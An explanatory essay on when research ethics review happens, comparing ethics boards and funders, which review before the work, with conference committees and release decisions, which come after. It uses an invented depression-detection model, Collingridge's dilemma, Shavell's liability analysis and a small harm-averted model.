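# Ethical review of research before and after the results exist: what each timing can and cannot catch

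## The points in a research project at which ethics can be reviewed

Ethical review of research is the examination of a study, by people who are not running it, for harm that the study or its results could cause. The best-known reviewer is the ethics board, a committee at a university, hospital or company that reads study plans before the work starts. It is called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States and a Research Ethics Committee in Britain. Funders can also review a project's ethics when they read proposals, as can conferences and journals when they read finished papers, and whoever decides whether to release a dataset or piece of software. These reviewers may all see the same project, but at different stages, so they know different things about it and can change different things.

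### One project from idea to release

In an invented example, four researchers at an American university want to train a model that estimates from a person's social media posts whether they are depressed. The researchers hope doctors will use it to find people who need help and have not asked for it. Real teams do this often enough that *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) surveys the available collections of posts.

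For the first few weeks, the project consists of conversations, and no committee has authority over it. A supervisor or colleague may object, and some institutions have experts whom researchers can consult. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) gives Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah as examples. The team can still change any part of the project or decide not to do it. But an adviser would have almost nothing to examine, because the team has not picked a platform and does not know whether posts reveal depression.

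Then the team applies for a grant. A panel reads some pages on the aim, data, method and budget, and it can refuse the money or attach conditions. Stanford University has added an ethics review to one large AI funding programme, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*. Researchers receive the money only after completing a process run by the Ethics and Society Review, a faculty panel drawn from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science. Such a panel might ask who besides doctors would want the depression model, or urge the team to bring in a psychiatrist and some former patients. Bernstein and colleagues prefer this stage because researchers have not yet fixed their data, models and tests. The panel cannot know yet, though, whether the model will work.

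The ethics board gets a more exact document, the study plan, that specifies which posts the team will copy, how it will store them and whether it will ask anyone's permission. A US board can approve the plan, demand changes or turn it down. The federal rules, published online in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), require the federally funded studies they cover to have approval before they begin.

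The rules may not apply here. A "human subject" is a living person with whom the researchers interact, or whose identifiable private information they use. Posts on an open platform are arguably not private, and secondary research on publicly available information is exempt anyway. So if the team keeps to public posts, it may never face a full review. Messages from a closed support group are a harder case. According to *Methodological ethical implications of social media content analysis*, a guidance page on ethics board review from Teachers College, Columbia University, posts on X may count as public, while posts in a Facebook group may still call for consent or the removal of identifying details. Most of the safeguards the page lists as ones a board might ask for fit the invented project closely. The team might have to leave out minors, remove usernames and locations, encrypt its files,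 and plan how to respond if someone posts that they are about to hurt themselves. However, a US board would not weigh the long-range effects of applying the results, because under the federal rules it should not.

The project can be reviewed again once data collection has started. Suppose the public posts turn out to be too few, and the team wants to add messages from a closed forum for people with depression. If a US board oversees the project, it has to approve that change before the team makes it, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants. Boards also recheck studies that needed a full committee meeting, normally at least once a year. The company that runs the platform can restrict collection too, for its own reasons. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* explains that Twitter and Reddit have both changed their terms of service and limited automated access,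 which has made new data harder and more expensive to get. Reviewers at this stage would have far better material than a plan, because they could read the posts themselves, including those by fifteen-year-olds and people in crisis. They could stop the collection and have the files deleted, but the team would still know what it had already read.

The team learns most during the experiments, which are usually the stage outsiders see least. In the US, the yearly ethics review normally ends once only data analysis remains. Suppose the team finds that its model can identify depression in people who have never mentioned it and may not know they have it. This would be useful to a doctor but worrying in anyone else's hands, and probably no rule obliges the team to tell anyone. The four researchers could still retrain, narrow or drop the model at this point. A company laboratory might have internal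 reviewers who would hear of the result, but a university group often has only its own judgement to rely on.

The team then posts a preprint, a version of the paper put online before peer review. Cranor and colleagues point out that preprint archives do not provide the oversight that publishers and conference committees do. Anyone who reviews the project later is reviewing a method that is already public.

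Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so the team submits its paper to one. The reviewers have a full account of the data, the error rates and whatever the team chose to write about possible harm. A worried reviewer can raise an ethics flag, which marks the paper as needing separate ethical examination. At many conferences the paper then goes to a conference ethics committee, which the organisers appoint. Conferences can reject the paper, ask for different wording, or make acceptance depend on removing a dataset, but they cannot do much about the research itself. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, observe that by submission authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and finished most of the experiments. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022), a study of why websites use outside services,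 went through such a review itself. It is positive about the quality of the scrutiny, but says that for the people whose behaviour a study has already examined, ethical review after submission "effectively comes too late".

Editors can still retract a paper after it is published, when they may have evidence that nobody had earlier, such as a complaint from a forum member who recognised her own words. Cranor and colleagues want every conference to have a procedure for such complaints, from the first report through the investigation to the retraction. A retraction takes away the paper's standing, but copies of the paper and the method it describes stay in circulation.

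Once the model is trained, the team, its university and perhaps the website that would host the files can decide whether to release it to everyone, to a few clinics they have vetted, or to nobody. They are in the best position to judge it because they can try it, for instance by giving it a consenting colleague's posts and seeing how little effort a diagnosis takes. The team cannot recall the model after strangers have downloaded it.

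Real projects do not keep to this order. Teams often release a model with the preprint, months before conference reviewers see the paper. Conferences also push authors towards openness, sometimes for good scientific reasons. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, told authors in its 2025 call for papers to share their data and code by default and to justify any exception. Under a rule like this, a depression research team that wanted to withhold its model would have to justify doing so.

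### Before and after the results

*Ex ante* review takes place before the research is done, when a funder considers the proposal or an ethics board considers the study plan. *Looking before we leap* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022), a British study of ethics boards and AI, uses the term for the boards' traditional practice of evaluating a project once, at the outset. *Ex post* review takes place after results exist, at paper submission or before publication or release. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) counts conference review as ex post because the project is complete by submission.

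Lawyers and economists often use "ex post" for what happens after somebody has suffered harm, such as a fine or a lawsuit. Ex post review of research usually happens earlier, after the results exist but before formal publication. The conference committee that reads the depression paper isn't punishing anyone, and if the dataset is still on the team's own computers, the committee can help to keep it there. Retraction is the closest that ex post review comes to a penalty. Some reviews don't fit neatly under either term. A board that considers the closed forum halfway through collection is acting ex ante for the forum's members, but late for everyone whose posts the team already holds.

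### Harm from doing the research and harm from its results

Conduct harm is harm done by carrying out the research. In the invented project, members of the support forum might find out that researchers have been copying their messages, and some might stop writing there. A few could lose the only place where they talk about their illness. Downstream harm comes from the use or misuse of the results, data, code or models after the research is done. For example, an employer might run the released model on applicants' accounts and reject everyone it marks as depressed.

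Organisations use different terms to separate the harms of doing research from the harms that may follow it. The USENIX Security call for papers asks authors to address both the negative outcomes of carrying out the research and those that could follow from publication. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes "research process harms" from "broader societal impacts", and finds that ethics boards have traditionally dealt only with the first.

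Research can lead to harm even when nobody intends it. The checklist that authors fill in for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, lists three ways this harm can happen, and a machine-learning paper, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), reprints the wording. A technology may hurt someone even when it works correctly and is used as intended, as when an accurate score puts a diagnosis on a patient's record that the patient never wanted there. It may give wrong results, which may lead a clinic to overlook a person in danger. Or people may misuse it, like the employer.

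Some downstream harms affect participants. If the team publishes its dataset and a stranger works out who wrote a post, the harm to that participant counts as downstream because it comes after the study has ended. An ethics board can still do something about this kind of harm, since protecting participants' privacy is part of its job. Teachers College suggests that boards ask how a team will reduce this risk when it shares data.

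Two more terms recur in arguments about downstream harm. Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. The depression model easily fits that description. The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) singles out a much smaller class, "dual use research of concern". ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a US health department page, defines this as life-science research that one could reasonably expect to yield something people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The depression model falls outside this class, which officials drew up with biology in mind.

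"Broader impact" means the effect of research on society beyond the study itself. The US National Science Foundation has long scored grant applications on "broader impacts" alongside "intellectual merit", focusing mostly on benefits. In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors for a broader impact statement covering the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits.

Prunkl and colleagues compared four kinds of review by timing and by the effects they consider. In the table, "narrow" reviews consider the effects of the research process itself, and "broad" reviews also consider future consequences, such as those of later applications.

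| Review | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards | Research on people | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Funders | All | Broad | Mainly good | Early |
| Several networking and measurement conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| NeurIPS impact statement (2020) | All except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |

None of the four reviews combines early timing, a broad scope and an active search for problems. Reviewers would discuss the employer's use of the model to screen applicants only after the model existed, unless the researchers raised it themselves. Stanford's panel tried to fill that gap.

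### Why medicine reviewed early and computing began late

Medicine adopted advance ethical review in response to its own abuses. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the judges who tried them in 1947 set out ten conditions for permissible experiments, the Nuremberg Code. In 1966 the American physician Henry Beecher reported serious ethical problems in 12 of 100 consecutive articles from a single leading journal (White, 2020, *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*). In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed 399 Black men with syphilis for 40 years and left them untreated, long after penicillin was known to work. Officials had reviewed the study several times, most recently in 1969, and let it continue, and rejecting a paper about it would not have helped the men.

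The boards are older than the Belmont Report of 1979, to which Bernstein and colleagues trace them. *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025) traces them to 1953, when the National Institutes of Health began to require a panel's approval for clinical studies in its own facilities. In July 1966 the Public Health Service made committee review, before a study started, a condition of virtually all its grants. Institutions wanted to know whether the committee should meet before they applied for a grant or after they won one, according to *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects*, a 1967 talk by Confrey, the official in charge of research grants at the National Institutes of Health. A committee that met before the application might waste its effort on a project that never got funded, and one that met after the award might object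 to a project that already had its grant. The Service insisted only that the review precede the investigation.

After Tuskegee, comprehensive federal regulations in 1974 gave ethical review a firmer legal basis. The Belmont Report then set out the principles behind the rules (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), and in 1991 fourteen other departments and agencies adopted the health department's rules as the "Common Rule", according to HHS's *Belmont Report 25th Anniversary*. Some in medicine also supported reviewing finished work. Beecher wanted journals to refuse results obtained unethically, as *Evolution of informed consent in research* notes.

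Computing had no comparable scandal in those years, and ethics boards were rare in the field. Most of its research also seemed to have no human subjects. Bernstein and colleagues explain that boards such as Stanford's consider studies of algorithms, unlike studies of human behaviour, to be outside their remit. Computing conferences, however, already had committees that read every submitted paper, so they could add an ethics check without building a new institution. Networking and measurement conferences such as SIGCOMM and IMC were judging the ethics of submissions before NeurIPS introduced its impact statements. *Ethics review of AI research* (2025), an account of a workshop that Oxford held while revising its own procedures, describes institutions across the world still trying to work out how their boards should handle AI projects.

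## Why timing matters: knowledge grows while the power to change shrinks

### Collingridge's dilemma

Medicine's early reviewers and computing's late reviewers face different halves of the same problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), though he was writing about whole technologies rather than single studies. He argued that while a technology is new, people can control it but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

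People know little about a technology's effects at the start because there is little to observe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people build it into products and use them widely. Collingridge called the later loss of control "entrenchment". By then users have formed habits and social practices around the technology, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) puts it, and changing it takes money and loses goodwill. Collingridge's own cases included system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These took years to build and tied up a great deal of capital, so mistakes were expensive to correct.

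Over a year or two, a research project also becomes better understood and harder to change. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reports interviews with researchers who study the internet by probing it or recording its traffic, and who may need ethical approval before they know what they will find. One said that you sometimes discover during the analysis that you also measured something else, perhaps something about people hidden in the metadata. Another ran a deliberately vulnerable system to study attackers and found that it had started to receive data from real users, because criminals had added it to a larger network of hijacked machines. An ethics board reading the study plan would have had no reason to ask about those users' data.

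A technology becomes entrenched gradually, and a government can still close a nuclear plant if it is willing to pay for it. A research team instead loses control suddenly, when it copies forum messages, posts a preprint, or has its model downloaded by strangers, and money cannot undo any of these. So which of these has already happened matters more than how old the project is.

Knowledge does not grow just because time passes. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* criticises Collingridge's dilemma for naming a timing problem without explaining why the knowledge is missing. It argues that people in different roles each hold part of the knowledge and fail to combine it. One of the internet researchers gave the example of a study that had people's browsers try to open blocked websites to detect censorship. By this account, the ethics board looked for the kinds of harm that psychology experiments cause,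 found none and saw no problem, although some of those people may have lived where visiting such a site is dangerous. Someone who knew those countries could have told the board this on the first day, so some of what early review misses depends on who sits on the committee.

### Keeping choices revisable

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He had little confidence in better forecasts and looked for decisions that people could reverse cheaply. One of his measures was "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. When nobody can predict that cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if they fail. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones.

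The depression team in the invented example could follow this advice without predicting anything about employers. It could copy 500 posts before copying five million, keep them on one server instead of sending them to partner laboratories, and hold back the model until conference reviewers have read the paper. One of the internet researchers described an ethics board that worked similarly. It approved the project for four months, then six, then another six in which the team scanned the internet, and finally let the team scan continuously.

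In the 2010s a movement in research policy called responsible innovation took up the same idea, and the European Union made it a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out the best-known version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They call for anticipation, reflexivity (researchers questioning their own assumptions), inclusion of people from outside, and responsiveness. Anticipation here means exploring what might happen rather than predicting what will. Responsiveness is a project's capacity to change direction as circumstances change or the public's values become clear. A reviewer who took this view would spend less time asking whether the depression model will cause harm, and more time asking what the team could still undo in six months and how it would find out that it needed to.

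Genus and Stirling think that the movement borrowed the dilemma but neglected much of the rest of Collingridge's work, above all his concern with accountability. They argue that, in practice, people can pay more attention to how to carry out an innovation that powerful institutions have already chosen than to whether to choose it. They also point out that Collingridge never explained how to work out in advance who will be affected, or how those people would get any influence. The depression team faces this difficulty, because it has no forum members to invite until it has picked a platform.

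Revisability helps when a project has small first steps. But some steps, such as publishing a method in full, have no small version, so somebody has to judge in advance whether to take them.

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Society could instead let people go ahead and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis of accident law, compared this with safety rules that apply beforehand. Four conditions decide which works better:

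- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves decisions with the people who run the activity, which is an advantage if they understand its risks better than officials do.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability gives too little incentive to people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could do.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** It also fails where victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or where the harm is spread thinly over many people.
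- **Administrative cost.** Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, while officials have to apply rules to everyone.

Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents suit liability, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need rules.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) sets this out formally. Let x be what someone spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. Society is best off when x + p(x)·h is as small as possible. But someone with assets y, whom victims sue with probability q, will minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y). For example, using invented figures, a laboratory that could do £100 million of damage, owns £10 million and faces a lawsuit half the time will take only as much care as a £5 million accident would justify. A regulator that can't tell risky parties from safe ones has to set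 one standard to fit the average, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell found that using both liability and regulation works best unless the threat of having to pay damages is very weak. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the riskier parties do more than it requires for fear of having to pay.

On knowledge, this carries over to research only in part. Researchers usually understand their methods better than their board does, and one of the internet researchers described a board set up for a medical faculty, with no computer scientist on it, that had no idea what the team was talking about. This favours leaving the judgement to researchers. But a specialist in biological weapons or online fraud may know much more than the researchers about how others could use the results. Shavell extended his model to cover a risk that only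 the regulator understands, and found that people who underestimate such a risk take even less care than weak incentives alone would lead them to.

The other conditions mostly favour rules. Many universities insure themselves, and Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that these universities could not pay for a catastrophe. Lawsuits are also hard to win. In 2007 poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British site, led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show that any specific party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. Smaller harms can go unnoticed. According to one of the internet researchers, a scan may crash somebody's mail server, and the operator reboots it without learning that a university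 was responsible. A job applicant rejected because of the depression model would probably never find out either.

Negligence liability has a further weakness, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, applies to research and development. Courts consider how carefully someone carried out an activity, but seldom whether they did too much of it. Negligence liability therefore gives a laboratory that meets the standard of care no reason to run fewer dangerous experiments.

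Liability seems to have lower administrative costs than board review, because a board has to read hundreds of harmless plans. But liability is costly once harm has happened. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to make funders consider the cost of possible accidents before they approve dangerous research. A laboratory would have to buy insurance against accidents and include the premium in its grant application. The funder would then weigh the project's scientific merit against something closer to its full cost to society. They expect that laboratories would stop reporting accidents if each one raised their premiums, so the rules might have to forbid such increases. They also expect that no insurer could cover a pandemic, so regulators would still have to deal with the worst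 risks.

A conference that rejects a paper on ethical grounds acts, like a court, after the researchers have made their choices. But a rejection compensates nobody, and the team loses one paper whether its research annoyed a few network operators or exposed thousands of patients. In Shavell's terms, the researchers have very few assets to lose.

### A small model

Suppose that a share *s* of the harm a project will do happens before its authors submit a paper. A scan that crashes routers has an *s* close to 1, and a method that someone misuses years later has an *s* close to 0. Early review catches a share *a* of the harmful projects, and averts a share *m* of the whole harm of each one it catches. Late review catches a share *b*, and averts a share *n* of the harm still to come. Early review then averts a·m of all the harm, late review averts b·n·(1 − s), and early review does better when

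a·m > b·n·(1 − s).

In Collingridge's dilemma, late reviewers know more, so *b* is larger than *a*, but early reviewers can change more, so *m* is larger than n·(1 − s).

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are harmful. Early review catches 40% of these, wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and averts 80% of the harm of the projects it catches. Late review catches 80%, wrongly flags 5%, and averts 50% of the harm still to come.

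| | Early review | Late review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful projects caught (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless projects wrongly flagged (of 980) | 98 | 49 |
| Chance that a flagged project is harmful | about 1 in 13 | about 1 in 4 |
| Share of all harm averted | 32% | 40% × (1 − s) |

Late review looks much better on the first three lines. But the two avert equal amounts of harm when *s* is 0.2, and early review averts more whenever over a fifth of the harm comes before submission. For a study that does half its harm while collecting data, late review averts only 20%.

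The crossing point is sensitive to the guesses. If early review caught 30% of harmful projects instead of 40%, early and late review would be equal at an *s* of 0.4. If it caught 50%, late review could never do better, even with all the harm still ahead. Nobody can observe the true figure directly, because the harm that a refused project would have done never happens. The calculation also treats all 20 projects as equally harmful. If one of them could start an epidemic, whether reviewers catch that one would matter far more to a funder than the averages.

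At an *s* of 0.2, each review leaves 68% of the harm it could still prevent. If every project goes through both reviews, about 46% of the harm remains (68% of 68%), so together they avert about 54%. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent and that early review reduces the harm before and after submission in the same proportion.

#### When the reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who assess a study before the results exist and those who assess it afterward will probably make some of the same errors, because both groups depend heavily on what the research team tells them. A harm the researchers never thought of will be missing from the study plan and probably from the paper too.

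With these numbers, overlap between the two reviews matters less than one might expect. Late review catches 16 projects, and early review had already caught at most 8 of them. Late review must therefore find at least 8 of the 12 that early review missed, and the two together still avert about 51%. Overlap also reduces the number of harmless projects that are wrongly flagged. If the two reviews' errors are independent, 142 harmless projects receive at least one false flag, but only 98 do if every late false flag falls on a project that early review had already flagged.

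A worse problem arises if late reviewers are less thorough when they see that an ethics board approved the study. Suppose they catch only 40% of the harmful projects that a board approved, but still catch 80% of those that no board approved. The two reviews together then avert about 44% of the harm.

#### When a preprint is already public

After a preprint is posted, much of the harm is still to come, but reviewers can no longer prevent it, which lowers *n* in the model. When *n* is below 0.4, early review averts more harm than late review, even if none of the harm has happened yet. If a public preprint cut *n* to 0.1 and *s* were 0.2, late review would avert about 6% of the harm, and both reviews together about 36%.

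How far *n* falls depends on what the team has released. If the depression team has posted its paper but not the messages or the trained model, a conference can still press the team to withhold them. Even without a preprint, an *n* of 0.5 may be too high. Nishi and colleagues traced some flagged papers to later versions and found that authors had left the methods and procedures unchanged in 83% of them.

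#### When false flags cost good research

So far the calculation has treated wrong flags as harmless. Suppose instead that each one does 2% as much damage as a harmful project, through delay, extra work or a good study that nobody carries out. Early review makes twice as many of these mistakes, so the crossing point moves from an *s* of 0.2 to about 0.32. If each wrong flag did more than about a fifteenth as much damage as a harmful project, early review would do more harm than good.

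A false flag probably has different consequences at each stage. At the proposal stage, it may lead only to a meeting and a revised paragraph, or it may end a study whose value nobody will ever know. Farquhar and colleagues describe how the scientists who reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus were criticized for promising only vague benefits. Those scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. A late false flag affects work that somebody has already paid for, but the authors can often submit it elsewhere. Early review also makes the other 894 projects wait, and several of the internet researchers found ethics boards slow.

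### Sunk costs and careers

A sunk cost is money or effort that people have already spent and cannot get back. In principle, only future costs and benefits should affect what they do next, but in practice sunk costs influence people a good deal. This is one reason why the power to change a project shrinks faster than the technical facts require.

Suppose the depression team considers doing without the closed forum. In the first month, the change would take an afternoon of replanning. A year later, the team would have to retrain the model on public posts, which might take two weeks of computing. That is still technically easy, but by then the conference deadline is ten days away, the forum messages give the best results in the paper, and one of the four researchers needs a publication to finish her doctorate. These pressures could keep the forum data in the study even if nobody on the team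 is callous.

Collingridge named two forces that apply here, competition and dogmatism. Competitors stop exploring alternatives and race to improve the option that everyone has already adopted, and experts who are attached to a technology find ways to avoid criticism of it. One of the internet researchers said that interest in a topic would probably bias any judgement of its risks and that someone else should judge them. The publishing system also makes criticism easier to avoid. One author whom Nishi and colleagues interviewed compared peer review to a coin flip, and if authors see it that way, the easiest response to an ethical objection is to send the paper to another conference.

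None of this is inevitable. The researcher whose test system began to receive strangers' data threw the data away, even though it might have been interesting to study.

Reviewers may also disregard harm that has already been done, and they can be right to do so. Suppose a study will do 10 units of harm to its participants and 2 more after publication, and will bring 8 units of benefit, nearly all of it through the published results. An ethics board that reviews the plan beforehand weighs 8 against 12 and should refuse. A conference committee can no longer prevent the 10, so if it counts only what its own decision can change, it weighs about 8 against 2 and should accept. A team with a harmful plan is therefore better off submitting to the conference without going through an ethics board. The best argument for Beecher's demand that journals refuse such work anyway is that refusal may deter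 the next team.

### Deterrence, learning and duties

The model leaves out this effect on the next team, because it counts only the harm that reviewers avert in the projects they review. Liability is supposed to work mainly in advance, because people who expect to pay for accidents take more care. Late review could work the same way. If 5 of the 20 harmful teams dropped or repaired their projects because they expected a strict conference committee, late review would account for 49% of the harm averted at an *s* of 0.2, instead of 32%. It would also prevent harm that happens before submission, which it otherwise can't do.

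There is some sign of this deterrence among the internet researchers. One advised following the ethical practice of the best papers, because some of the top conferences have very strict requirements. But another thought ethics sections had become "a fig leaf" that authors write to avoid blame later. Deterrence also depends on reviewers being predictable, and participants in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) complained that ethical standards in peer review are inconsistent and sometimes too strict. A team that expects lenient reviewers has little reason to change its plans, while a cautious team may avoid a good topic. Shavell describes a similar problem in the courts, where the risk of a mistaken verdict can make people take excessive care.

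The model also treats the catch rates as fixed, although reviewers and researchers learn. Collingridge thought the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake might come from earlier decisions of the same kind, even when nobody yet understands the new technology. Much of that knowledge comes from late review and complaints. A board that has heard how one closed forum reacted can ask better questions about the next, so late review of this year's projects may raise *a* for next year's. Researchers learn from finished work too. Many of the internet researchers took their ethical rules from supervisors and published papers, and one said some good practices are "not written down anywhere". Some of the security researchers wanted a body they could consult from the design of a study onwards, which would teach people before they made a mistake.

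Finally, some duties do not reduce to expected harm. If the depression team reads a closed forum without asking, it may wrong the members even if none of them finds out and nothing bad follows. In the model, that project is harmless and stopping it is an error. Consent also has to come before the research, because a later review cannot give the members back the choice of whether anyone read their messages.

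Researchers cannot always get consent first. One of the internet researchers estimated that getting consent for a scan would have meant writing to 60,000 network administrators and waiting years for replies. Another relied on implied consent, and doubted that anyone could balance risks whose probability nobody can assess. Even with good probabilities, the total harm averted does not show who suffers the remaining harm. The total would be the same if the 46% of harm that gets past both reviews fell entirely on the members of one support forum while patients at distant clinics received the benefit.

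## Review before the research begins: ethics boards and funders

If the depression team in the invented example wants to read a closed forum, an ethics board is responsible for protecting the forum's members. No one has that responsibility for the job applicants whom an employer might later screen with the model. In the US, a federal rule keeps boards from considering the risk to these applicants, and some funders have tried to address it instead.

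### What an ethics board looks at

The team sends its ethics board a protocol, which describes every procedure participants will go through and everything the team will show them. Bernstein and colleagues, who compared boards with their own panel at Stanford, note that boards work to regular deadlines, such as monthly ones, and rarely reject a study. A board with doubts usually sends the protocol back with comments. The team cannot use its grant to pay participants until the board approves the study.

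Many protocols never reach a full committee meeting. Some kinds of research are exempt, and exemptions can be quick and sensible. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their work, and their board declared the study exempt. US federal regulations (eCFR) also allow one or more experienced members to decide on the committee's behalf for certain studies with no more than minimal risk and for minor changes to approved studies.

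If a study is not exempt, the board has to find that it meets all the requirements in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. For the closed forum, the board would ask whether the team had kept the risks to members as low as a sound design allows, whether the remaining risks were reasonable given what members and science stood to gain, and whether the team had chosen its participants fairly. It would expect the team to get and document members' informed consent, protect their privacy, and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs that somebody was in danger. If the board thought that people with depression were vulnerable to pressure, the study would need additional safeguards.

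Approval of a protocol expires after a fixed period, such as three years, and the board can suspend or end it before then.

### The rule about long-range effects

Under the same federal rule, a board weighing risks against benefits should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Universities give their boards this instruction more or less word for word, as in the University of Pennsylvania's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023).

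The exclusion applies only to risks. A board may still count as a benefit "the importance of the knowledge" that a study is expected to produce. In the depression study, the board could therefore count the patients whom doctors might one day help, but not the applicants whom employers might reject.

The drafters gave no reason in the text, but their example suggests one. Suppose economists want to interview families about a welfare programme, and the results might persuade a government to cut it. A board that counted long-range effects could refuse the study because its members liked the programme, not to protect the families. The founders of the Stanford panel also accept a practical reason. Their website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, grants that it is reasonable to worry about boards overreaching, since almost every action carries some risk of harm. A committee that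 had to consider every later use of every finding might never approve anything.

The exclusion doesn't affect most AI research, because boards such as Stanford's already treat studies of algorithms as outside their remit. It does affect projects with participants. If volunteers in a study wear a stress sensor, for example, the board will consider whether the sensor harms them but not what employers might do with it.

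Boards could consider effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. Microsoft's research ethics programme, which has run since 2013, does so, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this as rare.

Researchers do not always know about the gap. Several of the people Do and colleagues interviewed relied on the board to warn them of unintended consequences, and one thought it eliminated most foreseeable negative effects. Others knew about the gap, and one said that the board leaves such consequences to individual researchers.

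### Stanford's condition on grant money

Bernstein and colleagues wanted a review that would reach every AI researcher, including those who would never volunteer for one. Checklists and drop-in sessions attract people who already care about ethics. Most AI researchers at Stanford could avoid the ethics board, but they often sought funding, so the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a condition of grants from the university's AI institute.

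Applicants submit a statement of one to several pages with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to the society the research is meant for, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

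The institute judges the proposals on merit first and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers never see the rating. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, then either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. The panel's chairs handle the later rounds, partly so that researchers do not fall out with the colleagues who criticised them. The process takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

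One large project aimed to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, whose data would train them, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing them with diverse groups of students. Both are much easier to plan at the proposal stage than to add to a finished system.

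Another project, closer to the depression model, proposed to sense workers' stress without attaching anything intrusive to them. The applicants knew that oppressive employers might want such a tool, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they wrote about protecting their data and said nothing about what they could do early on to prepare for the sensor being sold. The panel finally accepted a commitment to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This might influence other researchers, but it would not restrain an employer who bought the sensor.

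In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) went through at least one further round, and three of those ten went through several. The panel eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had left out. The most common concerns in the seed projects were these:

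| Risk | Statements that raised it (of 35) | Projects where the panel added it (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ethics board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Applicants were better at noticing gaps in their data than at identifying who the finished system might harm. Many also used the statement to discuss risks to participants, which the ethics board covers anyway.

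#### What the researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants, and researchers from 23 projects answered. The published percentages fit 26 people, so some projects probably sent more than one reply. Of these, 58%, which would be 15 people, said the ESR had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who had not needed a further round would do so only if they had to.

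The follow-up interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name something concrete they had changed. One of them, an engineer working on buildings that monitor their occupants' well-being, was considering making privacy the leading research question. Six others said it was too early to tell, and five thought nothing had changed. The last said the panel's concerns might have made a difference if they hadn't been about data the project had already collected. Review at the funding stage can therefore come too late for a team that started before it had the money.

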